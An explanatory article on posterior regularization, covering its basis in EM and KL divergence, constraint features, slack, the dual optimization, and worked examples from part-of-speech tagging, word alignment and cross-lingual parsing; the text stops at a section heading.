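# Posterior regularization: constraining what neural models output without labelling each example

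## What posterior regularization is for and the ideas it builds on

Posterior regularization trains probabilistic models using general statements about their outputs, instead of or in addition to a correct answer for every training example. A designer specifies a property that the outputs should have on average. Training then maximizes the model's usual objective minus a penalty for how far the model's predictions are from the nearest predictions that have the property. Researchers in natural language processing developed the method between 2007 and 2010 for models with hidden structure, and others have applied it to neural networks since about 2016.

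Part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on, shows the kind of problem posterior regularization addresses. Suppose a tagger's designer has plenty of plain text but no hand-tagged sentences. The designer knows that nearly every sentence has a verb, but ordinary training can't use this fact as a label because it doesn't determine the tag of any particular word. Building the fact into the model is also awkward. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) uses this example with a hidden Markov model, a simple tagger in which each tag depends only on the tag before it and each word only on its own tag. To guarantee a verb, the model would have to track, at every position, whether a verb occurs anywhere else in the sentence, and it would lose the short-range structure that makes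 it fast.

Training on such information is a form of weak supervision, in which the learner gets indirect, partial or noisy evidence instead of a correct label for each example. The evidence need not be a rule of grammar. Ganchev and colleagues trained parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish using automatic analyses of English translations, which were incomplete and often wrong. More recently, *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) treats known constraints on outputs as weak supervision for learning from fewer labelled examples. Researchers usually turn to weak supervision because labels cost money, but some also propose constraints of this kind for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot check item by item.

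### What likelihood leaves open

With no tagged sentences, the standard way to train the tagger is to maximize likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the text it has seen. Write x for the words of a sentence, y for a possible tagging and θ for the model's parameters. The tags are hidden variables (the literature also says latent variables): the model refers to them, but the data do not contain them. A hidden Markov model assigns a joint probability to words and tags together, and the likelihood of the sentence adds this up over all taggings:

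p_θ(x) = Σ_y p_θ(x, y)

A model with only two tags might give the sentence "Dogs bark" a joint probability of 0.012 with noun-noun, 0.006 with noun-verb, 0.0012 with verb-noun and 0.0008 with verb-verb. The sentence's likelihood is the sum of these, 0.02. Training changes θ to raise the sum of the log-likelihoods of all sentences.

The likelihood does not depend on which tagging is correct. Swapping the 0.006 of the correct tagging, noun-verb, with the 0.012 of noun-noun would leave the likelihood at 0.02. The model also has no notion of nouns or verbs, only state 1 and state 2, which the designer has named. Maximum-likelihood training will use the two states for whatever division of the vocabulary best predicts the words, which may not be the division into nouns and verbs.

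Dividing each joint probability by the likelihood gives the model's distribution over taggings once the words are known:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(x, y) / p_θ(x)

This is the posterior in "posterior regularization". For "Dogs bark" it gives noun-noun a probability of 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6, noun-verb 0.3, verb-noun 0.06 and verb-verb 0.04. The expected number of verbs in the sentence is therefore 0.3 + 0.06 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.44. The designer knows that there should be at least one, which is a statement about this distribution.

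### Expectation-maximization

Maximizing the likelihood directly is hard, because the best parameters depend on the tags and the best guess at the tags depends on the parameters. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin named in 1977, gets round this by alternating between the two. The E step holds the parameters fixed and computes the posterior over the hidden variables:

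q(y) = p_θ(y | x)

The M step treats q as if it were a set of fractional labels and picks the parameters that fit them best:

θ_new = argmax_θ Σ_y q(y) log p_θ(x, y)

For a tagger, both steps are based on counting. Suppose "run" occurs twice in the text, and the E step assigns a probability of 0.9 that it is a verb in one sentence and 0.3 in the other. The expected number of uses of "run" as a verb is then 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If the text has 12 expected verbs in all, the M step sets the probability of "run", given a verb, to 1.2 / 12 = 0.1. The next E step uses the new parameters, and the two steps repeat. No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may settle on a local maximum that is not the highest one.

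Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, tested how well EM recovers real parts of speech. He ran it on the words of the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus, with 50 hidden states and ten random starting points, then matched the states to the human tags. This tagged 62% of words correctly when several states could match the same tag, and 40% when each tag could have only one state. Human tags are very uneven in size (six of them cover more than 55% of the words), whereas EM gave each state a roughly equal share, so presumably several states were dividing up the words of one large tag. Accuracy also fell in the early rounds and recovered only after about a hundred, although EM was raising the likelihood throughout.

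Likelihood may not explain all of this. Cutting the number of states from 50 to 25 raised Johnson's stricter score to 46%, a gain about as large as the one he got from a statistical prior that favours uneven tags. *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)* (Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad, 2008) emphasises where the algorithm starts.

A cleaner case comes from word alignment, the task of linking each word in a sentence to its counterpart in a translation. Here the links are the hidden variables. In *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints* (2007), Graça, Ganchev and Taskar showed how an ordinary model aligned the English sentence "it was an animated, very convivial game" with its Spanish version. The model linked "convivial" to five of the nine Spanish tokens, including the words for "played", "manner" and "and". Specialists call such a word a garbage collector.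 Because it is rare, the model has few other occurrences of it to account for, and can raise the likelihood by using it to explain Spanish words that have no obvious source. With constraints that ruled this out, "convivial" kept only its link to "cordial", and alignments improved on every measure they used, in both language pairs and at every size of training set. Yet in the runs where they tracked likelihood, the unconstrained model always had the higher one. A better search for the maximum would not have helped, because the model with the worse alignments had the higher likelihood.

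### KL divergence and the change to the E step

Graça and his co-authors needed a way to measure how far the model's posterior was from an acceptable one. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

If p gives a word a probability of 0.8 of being a noun and 0.2 of being a verb, and q gives it 0.5 for each, then KL(q ‖ p) is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. The order matters, since KL(p ‖ q) for the same pair is about 0.19, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. KL(q ‖ p) also grows very large when q puts weight on an outcome to which p gives almost no probability.

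EM has a neat description in these terms. Both of its steps increase the same quantity:

F(q, θ) = log p_θ(x) − KL(q ‖ p_θ(y | x))

The E step does so by choosing q and the M step by choosing θ. In ordinary EM nothing limits the choice of q, so the E step sets it equal to the posterior and the KL term vanishes. Graça and colleagues restricted the E step to distributions that have the required property, such as at least one verb per sentence on average, and left the M step as it was. If the model's posterior lacks the property, q can no longer match it and some divergence remains. They proved that the altered procedure maximizes the log-likelihood minus this remaining divergence, so it trades some likelihood for a posterior that is closer to having the property.

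In their simplest demonstration, a model had to sort nine points on a plane, arranged in columns, into three clusters. Ordinary EM made each column a cluster. When every column was required to contain a member of each cluster, the same model grouped the points across the columns instead. Either grouping is an acceptable description of the points, but only the designer can say which is useful, because that depends on what the clusters are for.

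### Posteriors over outputs, not over weights

Posterior regularization constrains the predictions a model makes with a single setting of its parameters, θ. The name can be confusing because in Bayesian statistics "posterior" often means a distribution over the parameters, p(θ | data), which expresses how plausible different settings are after seeing the data. Posterior regularization does not require this distribution.

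Posterior regularization also differs from a penalty on the weights, such as the common one that discourages large weights. Such a penalty depends on θ alone and would be the same whatever sentences the model had to tag. Ganchev and colleagues allow for one in their objective, but as a separate term. Their main argument for constraining predictions is that much of what people know is easy to state about outputs but hard to state about parameters. For example, "run" can be a noun or a verb but never an adverb, and most words are similarly limited to a few tags. But a hidden Markov model has parameters for how likely each tag is to produce each word, so a prior that favours sparse parameters pushes each tag towards having few words, rather than each word towards having few tags.

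In tests on English, Portuguese and Bulgarian text, the posterior constraint and the prior both reduced the number of tags per word to about the level in human annotation, which plain EM did not. In all three languages, the states carried the most information about the true tags when the constraint was on the posterior, while the prior often did worse than plain EM on this measure. With at most one state per tag, the posterior constraint still beat EM but did not always beat the prior.

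The posterior is simpler to obtain from a neural classifier, because no division is necessary. The classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns a score for each class into a probability. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. These probabilities are p_θ(y | x), the distribution over an unknown label given the input, so the posterior is the predicted distribution. The term is also used for text generators. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, call a language model's distribution over responses its posterior.

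Unlike the tagger, a classifier assigns no probability to its inputs, only to labels given inputs, so an unlabelled example has no likelihood to maximize and ordinary training cannot use it. A constraint can make the example useful because it applies to the classifier's predictions whether or not anyone knows the label. How useful depends on how much the constraint excludes. Ganchev and colleagues point out that if it permits only one labelling of the data, the method becomes ordinary supervised training. If the constraint is loose, many classifiers satisfy it, and with no labels and no penalty on the weights, they all score equally well. "At least one verb per sentence" is a fairly loose constraint, which excludes some bad taggers but leaves many others.

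### From hidden structure to neural networks

The 2007 paper dealt with clustering and word alignment. The long 2010 article turned the idea into a general framework that allows for constraints the data cannot fully satisfy and for models that, like classifiers, predict labels without modelling inputs. Besides alignment and tagging, it covered grammar learning and training pairs of models to agree with each other. In most of these applications, the constraint took the place of labels, at least for the language or task at hand.

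In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) combined posterior regularization with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's predictions. They adjusted a network's predictions to agree better with a set of rules, then trained the network on a mixture of the adjusted predictions and the true labels. They noted that their procedure would resemble the earlier method if the rules acted on separate, unlabelled data, but reported that for strong results it was "crucial" to apply both parts to the same labelled examples. Meng and colleagues take a similar approach with language models, adding to the normal loss on a training corpus a penalty for straying from outputs that meet a requirement, in their case that responses should not be toxic.

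Many neural uses of posterior regularization therefore add constraints to labelled data rather than replacing the labels. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) returns to EM but still relies on reference answers. It trains language models of seven to eight billion parameters to revise their own answers, using as the hidden variable a written "principle" that explains how to get from a first answer to a better one. In the E step, the model proposes principles and revisions, and the algorithm keeps revisions that move closer to a reference answer. The M step trains the model on what was kept. The idea of limiting the principles to a short, readable list comes from posterior regularization, but the exact calculation required too much computation for networks of this size, so the method groups similar principles together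 instead. Over several rounds, win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose by 8 to 10%. Training on the short list worked about as well as training on all the principles, or better, so the constraint made the principles readable with little or no loss in performance. The improvement itself was guided by the reference answers.

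## Writing a requirement as a set of allowed output distributions

To use "at least one verb per sentence" in training, the designer has to restate it as a condition on probabilities. This starts with a constraint feature φ(x, y), a function that measures some property of a possible output y for an input x. Here the property is the number of verbs. The designer then limits the feature's average value under a distribution q over outputs:

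E_q[φ(x, y)] = Σ_y q(y) φ(x, y)

Optimization texts usually write limits as upper bounds, so Ganchev and colleagues flip the sign. Their φ is minus the number of verbs in y, and its average may be at most −1. The constraint set Q contains every distribution that respects the bound b:

Q = { q : E_q[φ(x, y)] ≤ b }, with b = −1

The tagger described earlier gave "Dogs bark" an expected verb count of 0.44. Its average φ is therefore −0.44, and its posterior lies outside Q. A distribution that puts all its probability on noun-verb is inside Q, and so is one that splits its probability equally between noun-noun and verb-verb, because both average one verb.

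Adding requirements adds features. If every sentence should also have a noun, φ becomes a pair of numbers and b a pair of bounds, so a corpus of 10,000 sentences has 20,000 constraints. These features are not part of the model, so its structure stays the same whatever requirements the designer adds.

### The penalty and its two limits

In terms of Q, the training objective described earlier is:

J(θ) = L(θ) − min_{q ∈ Q} KL(q ‖ p_θ(y | x))

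L(θ) is the log-likelihood of the text, plus terms for any labelled examples and any prior on the parameters. For "Dogs bark", the closest allowed distribution gives noun-noun 0.23, noun-verb 0.45, verb-noun 0.09 and verb-verb 0.23, for an average of exactly one verb. Its divergence from the posterior is 0.40. The log-likelihood is log 0.02, or −3.91, so J is −3.91 − 0.40 = −4.31. New parameters can increase J by making the sentence more probable or by raising the expected number of verbs in it.

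If Q contains every distribution, the closest one to the posterior is the posterior itself. The penalty is then zero, which leaves ordinary maximum likelihood. At the other extreme, Q contains a single distribution, with all its probability on one labelling y*. The divergence is then −log p_θ(y* | x), and for a sentence with no other terms in its objective,

J(θ) = log p_θ(x) + log p_θ(y* | x) = log p_θ(x, y*)

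This is what supervised training maximizes. If y* is noun-verb, J is log 0.02 + log 0.3 = log 0.006, the log of the joint probability of the correct tagging. Ganchev and colleagues give this limit as one reason for the order of the two distributions in the divergence. If the order were reversed, the penalty would be infinite for any model that gave y* a posterior probability below 1.

A designer can also soften the penalty by multiplying it by a weight between 0 and 1. The training algorithm in the 2010 article does not work for weights above 1, so a designer who wants to enforce the requirement more strongly has to tighten Q instead.

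### Why the rule holds only on average

The closest allowed distribution for "Dogs bark" still gives noun-noun a probability of 0.23, even though it has no verb. Verb-verb has two, which raises the average number of verbs enough to meet the requirement. The notation could also express the strict rule that every tagging must contain a verb, by setting φ to 1 for a tagging without verbs and 0 for any other, and b to 0. The closest distribution would then drop noun-noun and rescale the rest to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, at a penalty of 0.92.

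The strict version is hard to compute. With 17 tags, a sentence of 20 words has about 4 × 10²⁴ possible taggings. A hidden Markov model can average over all of them without listing them because its probabilities are products of small factors, each involving one word or two neighbouring tags. The number of verbs is a sum with one term per word, so reweighting taggings by their verb count adjusts each factor separately without changing this structure. "Contains no verb" can't be written as such a sum. For a single rule, a programmer could add a flag to each state to record whether a verb has occurred yet, but this doubles the number of states, and each further rule doubles it again.

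Word alignment has no such easy fix. If every alignment had to be one-to-one, the algorithm would have to sum over all one-to-one matchings between two sentences, a counting problem with no known fast general method. Requiring that each word have at most one link on average takes only one additive feature per word.

The difference between the average rule and the strict rule matters most when q spreads its probability over several taggings. Once q puts nearly all its probability on one tagging, that tagging usually has to contain the verb.

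### Slack

The objective makes sense only if Q contains at least one distribution, and a designer can easily break this condition by accident. For example, requiring at least one verb and at least one noun in the one-word sentence "Yes" leaves Q empty, because the expected numbers of verbs and nouns in one word cannot add up to more than 1. Such conflicts are hard to spot when a program generates thousands of constraints from the data.

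One remedy is to allow violations up to a cap:

Q = { q : E_q[φ] − b ≤ ξ for some ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε }

The slack ξ lists how far each constraint may exceed its bound, and the norm ‖ξ‖ turns the list into one number, such as the total or the largest entry. With a cap of 0.2 on this norm, "Dogs bark" needs only 0.8 expected verbs, and the penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.17. A cap can still be too small for some sentences, such as "Yes", which needs a total slack of at least 1.

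The alternative is to put a price σ on slack instead of limiting it:

J(θ) = L(θ) − min_{q, ξ} [ KL(q ‖ p_θ(y | x)) + σ‖ξ‖ ], subject to E_q[φ] − b ≤ ξ

Any constraint can now be violated for a penalty, so the objective always has a value. For "Dogs bark", a penalty of about 0.92 per missing verb gives the same slack of 0.2, and with any penalty above about 1.35 the closest distribution satisfies the constraint fully. Ganchev and colleagues note that for every cap on the slack, some penalty produces the same trained parameters, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

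Slack widens the set of allowed distributions, whereas the KL penalty discourages the model from staying outside that set but doesn't prevent it. Even if a tagger is trained with no slack, its expected number of verbs may still be below one in some sentences, particularly new ones.

### Models that do not predict their inputs

Like a neural classifier, a conditional random field (a tagger that scores whole tag sequences for a given sentence) assigns no probability to its inputs. For such models, which the literature calls discriminative, the objective is

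J_D(θ) = log p_θ(Y_L | X_L) + log p(θ) − min_{q ∈ Q} KL(q(Y) ‖ p_θ(Y | X))

where X_L and Y_L are the labelled inputs and their labels, X is the unlabelled data with possible labellings Y, and p(θ) is a prior on the parameters. The unlabelled data appear only in the last term, so they contribute nothing beyond the constraint.

If Q allows only one labelling Y*, the last term becomes log p_θ(Y* | X). With a looser Q, the term is zero for every model whose output distribution is in Q. Without labels, only the prior then distinguishes between these models, for example by favouring small weights, and the prior contains no information about verbs. A discriminative model therefore needs a more informative constraint than one that also models the text.

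### Two classifiers that should agree

Ganchev and colleagues used the discriminative version to train pairs of classifiers that use different parts of the same example. In one task, the classifiers predicted what type of thing a name in a news story refers to. One used the name and the other used the three words on either side. Most names were unlabelled, but both classifiers should give the same answer for each name.

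The model here is the pair, with probability p₁(y₁)p₂(y₂) for the two predicted labels. Each possible label y has its own constraint feature, which is 1 if only the first classifier predicts y, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Every feature must average exactly zero, so Q contains the joint distributions in which both classifiers give each label the same probability. The closest of these has a simple form:

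q(y) ∝ √(p₁(y) p₂(y))

If one classifier gives two labels 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.5 each, q gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The penalty works out as

−2 log Σ_y √(p₁(y) p₂(y))

which is twice the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap. It is 0.11 in this example and about 3.2 for two classifiers that are each 99% sure of opposite labels. Two classifiers that are 99% and 99.9% sure of the same label pay almost nothing. A penalty on the squared difference between raw scores would behave less sensibly, since it would treat scores of 1000 and 1001 like scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

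With 500 labelled names and about 30,000 unlabelled ones, training for agreement raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.4%. With 2,000 labelled names, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.8%. Some of this gain could have come from combining two predictions, so the researchers also combined two classifiers trained only on the labelled names. That gave 74.4% and 83.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from training for agreement.

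Another experiment tested whether a classifier trained on reviews of one type of product could judge reviews of another as positive or negative. Here the two views were a random split of the features. Across 12 pairs of product types, agreement beat the best ordinary classifier by 2.1 points on average, though it did worse on one pair.

Requiring the two classifiers to agree helps less when labels are plentiful. On the task of finding noun phrases, it raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 73.2 to 78.2 with ten labelled sentences. The gain had vanished by 200 sentences, and with 500 the constrained model scored 90.6 and the unconstrained one 91.3. A likely reason is that the classifiers shouldn't always agree. Sometimes the neighbouring words don't determine the answer, and a classifier that sees only those words should be less sure than its partner.

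### A parser trained on another language's grammar

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to a parent, such as an object noun to its verb. Good parsers need thousands of hand-analysed sentences, which most languages lack, but many languages have texts with English translations. Ganchev, Gillenwater and Taskar (2009), in *Dependency Grammar Induction via Bitext Projection Constraints*, parsed the English side automatically and copied each link to the Bulgarian or Spanish side wherever both linked words had counterparts there.

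When the researchers ran existing Bulgarian and Spanish parsers on the same texts, only 71.9% of the carried-over links matched the parsers' output in Bulgarian and 64.4% in Spanish. Treating the carried-over links as correct labels would teach a new parser many mistakes. There was also only about one carried-over link for every two words in both languages.

The constraint feature is therefore the share of a sentence's carried-over links that appear in a given parse, and its average must be at least 0.9. If a sentence has ten such links, the expected number in the parse must be at least nine. The parser can give any one link zero probability, or give several links probabilities slightly below one. Short sentences leave less freedom, since with three links the expected number must be at least 2.7. The researchers chose 0.9 without using annotated parses, by training with different values on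 one part of the parallel text and keeping the model that preserved the most links on the other part.

For comparison, they completed each set of links into a full parse at random and trained on the result as if it were correct. After training on 10,000 sentences with the constraint, their discriminative parser found the right parent for 66.9% of words in Bulgarian and 70.6% in Spanish, compared with 63.8% and 67.6% when trained on the random completions. For a generative parser, which also models the sentence's part-of-speech tags, the gain was only 1.3 points in each language. Without any English data, the generative parser reached at most 55.4% in Bulgarian and 41.7% in Spanish, and its results varied drastically with the starting point, according to the 2010 article by Ganchev and colleagues. Most of the benefit came from the English links, and using them through the constraint worked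 somewhat better than completing the parses at random.

In Bulgarian, a few hand-written rules mattered more than the constraint. The annotators of the test data had made choices that English parses do not reflect, such as making an auxiliary verb the parent of the main verb. Two rules that adjusted the links for such choices raised the discriminative parser's accuracy from 66.9% to 77.5%. In Spanish, three rules raised it by less than two points. Ganchev and colleagues reported that, with the rules, their parsers matched supervised ones trained on 30 to 140 sentences. The Bulgarian experiment still relied on annotation, because the part-of-speech tags came from a tagger trained on a hand-annotated Bulgarian corpus. All the tests used sentences of at most ten words.

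### Few tags for each word

Some requirements concern the whole corpus rather than one sentence. The word "stock" can be a noun or a verb, so every occurrence should get one of those two tags, however often the word appears. If the tags were known, a program could count how many different ones "stock" receives. *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* (Graça, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011) extends this count to probabilities by taking each tag's highest probability across all occurrences of the word and summing these values over the tags.

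Suppose a word occurs twice, with probabilities of 0.9 for verb and 0.1 for noun the first time, and 0.3 and 0.7 the second. Its count is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Once one occurrence has paid for a tag, other occurrences can use it up to the same probability for free, so the cheapest way to lower the total is to remove tags that only a few occurrences need. In the notation of constraint features, φ is 1 if a particular occurrence of a word has a particular tag and 0 otherwise. For each word w and tag t, a ceiling c_wt limits the average of φ at every occurrence, and the objective charges for the ceilings:

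min_{q, c} [ KL(q ‖ p_θ) + σ Σ_{w,t} c_wt ], subject to E_q[φ_wti] ≤ c_wt for every occurrence i

This is the penalized form of slack with every bound b set to zero. With a penalty weight of zero, it reduces to ordinary EM. With a very high weight, every occurrence of a word gets the same distribution over tags regardless of context, which would be wrong for "stock". The penalty does not push each occurrence towards certainty. In a worked example, most of a word's 15 occurrences became less certain as the count fell from nearly 4 to just over 1.

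Graça, Ganchev and colleagues, in *Posterior vs. Parameter Sparsity in Latent Variable Models*, measured how far EM is from human annotation on this count. For common words, taggers trained on human labels averaged between 1.04 and 1.23 in three languages, and taggers trained by EM between 3.51 and 4.57. The researchers then compared EM with the penalty (at σ = 32) and with a prior that favours sparse parameters. Accuracy, in per cent, depends on whether several hidden states may stand for the same human tag:

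| Language and matching | EM | Sparse prior | Posterior penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, several states per tag | 64.0 | 60.4 | 69.2 |
| Bulgarian, several states per tag | 59.4 | 54.9 | 66.0 |
| English, several states per tag | 67.5 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Portuguese, one state per tag | 40.4 | 51.1 | 43.2 |
| Bulgarian, one state per tag | 42.0 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| English, one state per tag | 46.4 | 52.8 | 49.5 |

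The figures are averages over ten random starts. For the prior, they come from whichever of its two settings did better with one state per tag. The prior does best in Portuguese and English with one state per tag partly because the penalized model tended to spread nouns over four states, and one-to-one matching counts three of those as wrong. Limiting the number of tags per word doesn't prevent this, because a noun that always stays in the same state already has a count of 1.

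The 2011 article by Graça and colleagues repeated the comparison with EM on six test sets in five languages, without adjusting σ for the new ones. With several states allowed per tag, the penalty gained about 6.5 points on average. Giving the tagger spelling information, such as suffixes and capital letters, gained about as much by itself. The researchers describe the two improvements as nearly additive, but the penalty added only 1.6 points on average when the tagger already had the spelling information. The model with spelling information seems to have learned part of what the constraint was supplying.

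The same idea works for grammar, where only some pairs of tags can be parent and child. For example, nouns do not normally govern verbs. In *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues (2011) penalized the number of different parent-child tag pairs that a parser uses. This raised accuracy over EM by an average of 6.5 points across 12 languages, with gains of at least one point in nine, and required no translations or hand-made parses.

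## Computing the nearest allowed distribution and training on it

The closest allowed distribution for "Dogs bark" has four probabilities, but a 20-word sentence has far too many to adjust one by one. Training is still practical because the solution has a known form with only one unknown per constraint, the multiplier λ.

### The form of the solution

The projection minimizes KL(q ‖ p_θ) while keeping E_q[φ] ≤ b and making the probabilities in q add up to 1. The standard technique, due to Lagrange, attaches a price to each condition and adds the cost of breaking it to the divergence:

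Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p_θ(y | x) ) + λ · ( Σ_y q(y) φ(x, y) − b ) + γ ( Σ_y q(y) − 1 )

Here λ holds one price per constraint, none of them negative, and γ is the price for the probabilities not adding up to 1. At the minimum, a tiny change in any single q(y) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to q(y) is zero:

log q(y) + 1 − log p_θ(y | x) + λ · φ(x, y) + γ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives

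q(y) = p_θ(y | x) exp( −λ · φ(x, y) ) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) exp( −λ · φ(x, y) ) rescales the results to add up to 1 and absorbs the constants. Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its constraint features. Two taggings with the same number of verbs therefore stay in the same proportion to each other, and a tagging that the model considers impossible stays impossible.

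Substituting this solution back leaves a problem in λ alone, which optimization texts call the dual:

maximize −b · λ − log Z(λ) over λ ≥ 0

Ganchev and colleagues show that, as long as Q is not empty, the maximum of this expression equals the smallest divergence. The expression is concave in λ, so a search that keeps increasing it can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. If the model already satisfies every constraint, all the multipliers are zero and q is the model's own distribution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves the same for a language model's distribution over responses under one average constraint, where the multiplier is zero exactly when the model already satisfies the constraint.

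In the dual with one constraint, the penalty σ on slack caps the multiplier. "Dogs bark" needs a multiplier of 1.35 to reach one expected verb, which is why any σ above 1.35 left no violation.

### Two words and one verb

Suppose a tagger gives the two words in a sentence independent probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 of being verbs. The expected number of verbs is 0.5, but the designer requires at least 1.

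Since φ is minus the number of verbs, exp(−λφ) multiplies a tagging's probability by e^λ for each verb in it. For independent words, this is the same as multiplying each word's odds of being a verb by e^λ. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.429. Two probabilities add up to 1 exactly when the product of their odds is 1, so

0.25 × 0.429 × e^(2λ) = 1

This gives e^λ ≈ 3.06 and λ ≈ 1.12. The new odds are 0.76 and 1.31, which correspond to probabilities of 0.433 and 0.567. The four taggings change as follows:

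| Tagging | Model | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| No verb | 0.56 | 0.246 |
| First word only | 0.14 | 0.188 |
| Second word only | 0.24 | 0.321 |
| Both words | 0.06 | 0.246 |

The divergence is λ − log Z(λ) = 1.117 − 0.825 = 0.292 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The probability of having no verb falls from 0.56 to about 0.25. It now equals the probability of having two verbs, so the average is exactly one. The probabilities of both one-verb taggings grow by the same factor, about 1.34, because the constraint feature has the same value for both.

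With more words or more constraints there is usually no such shortcut, and a program has to search for λ. The slope of the dual with respect to λ is E_q[φ] − b, the amount by which the current q violates the constraint. In the example, this is one minus the expected number of verbs. At λ = 0, the slope is 0.5. Repeatedly adding the current slope to λ gives 0.5, 0.79, 0.95 and 1.03, roughly halving the remaining error each time. If a step would make a multiplier negative, the program sets that multiplier to zero.

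### Why the projection costs no new machinery

Each step of this search needs the average of φ under the current q. For a hidden Markov model, the forward-backward algorithm can compute this average by sweeping the sentence once in each direction and adding up the probability of all taggings that pass through each tag at each position. The work grows with sentence length times the square of the number of tags, so a 20-word sentence with 17 possible tags takes a few thousand operations per sweep.

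The algorithm works only on products of small factors, so φ has to be a sum over the same parts as the model, as the verb count is. Write ψ_c for the model's factor for part c of the output (a single word's tag or two neighbouring tags) and φ_c for that part's share of φ. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

q(y) ∝ Π_c ψ_c(y_c) exp( −λ · φ_c(y_c) )

To apply the verb constraint, a program multiplies the factor for "verb" at every position by e^λ and runs the same algorithm as before. Graça and colleagues noted in their 2007 paper that a feature may instead link parts that the model treats separately. In that case, q needs larger factors and computing it takes more work.

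Constraints on single sentences also let the program project one sentence at a time, without keeping the predictions for the whole corpus in memory. The penalty on the number of tags per word doesn't allow this, because it depends jointly on every occurrence of a word.

The search can still take most of the training time. The 2007 paper advised that five to ten steps per round were enough, but a later, larger study of word alignment found that stopping early made the alignments worse. In *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010) varied how close to zero the slope had to be before the search could stop. On 10,000 English-French sentence pairs, tightening this tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 70% to 85%, but it also raised training time from 14 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes. They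 suggested that starting each search from the previous round's multipliers, or using a better optimizer, would save some of this time.

### The training loop

Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each unlabelled input, compute the model's distribution and project it onto the constraint set to get q.
2. Hold q fixed and choose the parameters that maximize Σ_y q(y) log p_θ(x, y), summed over the inputs.

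This is expectation-maximization with a projection added to the E step. In a hidden Markov model, the M step still adds up fractional counts and divides. The two words in the example now contribute 0.433 and 0.567 of a verb to these counts, instead of the 0.2 and 0.3 that ordinary EM would use.

For a classifier, the second step maximizes Σ_y q(y) log p_θ(y | x) instead, which is the usual cross-entropy training with q as a soft label. If the classifier could set the two words' probabilities freely and the objective had no other terms, one round would move them to 0.433 and 0.567 and reduce the penalty from 0.292 to zero. But real models share parameters across inputs, so fitting q in one sentence changes the predictions for others, and the next round has to project again.

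The proof that the objective never falls uses F(q, θ), the quantity that both steps of EM increase, with L(θ) as its likelihood term. The training objective J(θ) is the highest value of F that any q in the constraint set can reach. Let θ₀ be the current parameters, q₁ their projection, θ₁ the parameters fitted to q₁, and q₂ the next projection. Then

J(θ₀) = F(q₁, θ₀) ≤ F(q₁, θ₁) ≤ F(q₂, θ₁) = J(θ₁)

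The two equalities hold because each projection picks the best q for its parameters. The first inequality holds because the fitting step maximizes F over θ with q fixed. The second holds because q₂ is the best q in the constraint set for θ₁, and q₁ is also in that set.

For this argument to work, the fitting step only needs to find a θ₁ that doesn't lower F, not the best parameters. This matters for models that learn by small gradient steps. But if the projection's search for λ stops early, F(q₁, θ₀) may be below J(θ₀), and a round can then lower the objective.

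Scaling the penalty by a weight α between 0 and 1 changes only the fitting step, where the soft labels become a mixture with weight α on q and 1 − α on the model's predictions from the start of the round. The algorithm can't use an α above 1, because the model's predictions would then have a negative weight and the proof would fail.

### What the proof leaves open

An objective that never falls can still level off at a poor solution. The projection has a single best answer, but the choice of θ usually does not. Ganchev et al. point out that even converging to a point where the slope is zero requires further assumptions about the likelihood and the range of the parameters.

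Known results for ordinary EM rule out a general guarantee of reaching a good solution, because ordinary EM is the special case in which the constraint set contains every distribution. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) shows that for some models that sort points into bell-shaped clusters, EM from random starting points ends at a bad solution with high probability, and the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with the number of clusters. The usual advice, as in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), is to run EM several times and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. With constraints, solutions should be compared by J instead, because likelihood alone ignores how far each solution is from the constraint set.

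A good constraint can make training less sensitive to the parameters' initial values. The generative parser that varied so much without English data became stable when it was constrained by the links carried over from English. It learned the structure of the new language even when all its parameters started out equal.

The proof also doesn't show that the model will satisfy the constraint. On the training data, the fitting step may be unable to reproduce q, either because the model is too simple or because matching q would lower the likelihood too much. The objective has no term for new inputs. In the experience of Ganchev and his co-authors, a model with enough capacity typically comes fairly close to satisfying the constraint.

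### Word alignment with 100,000 sentence pairs

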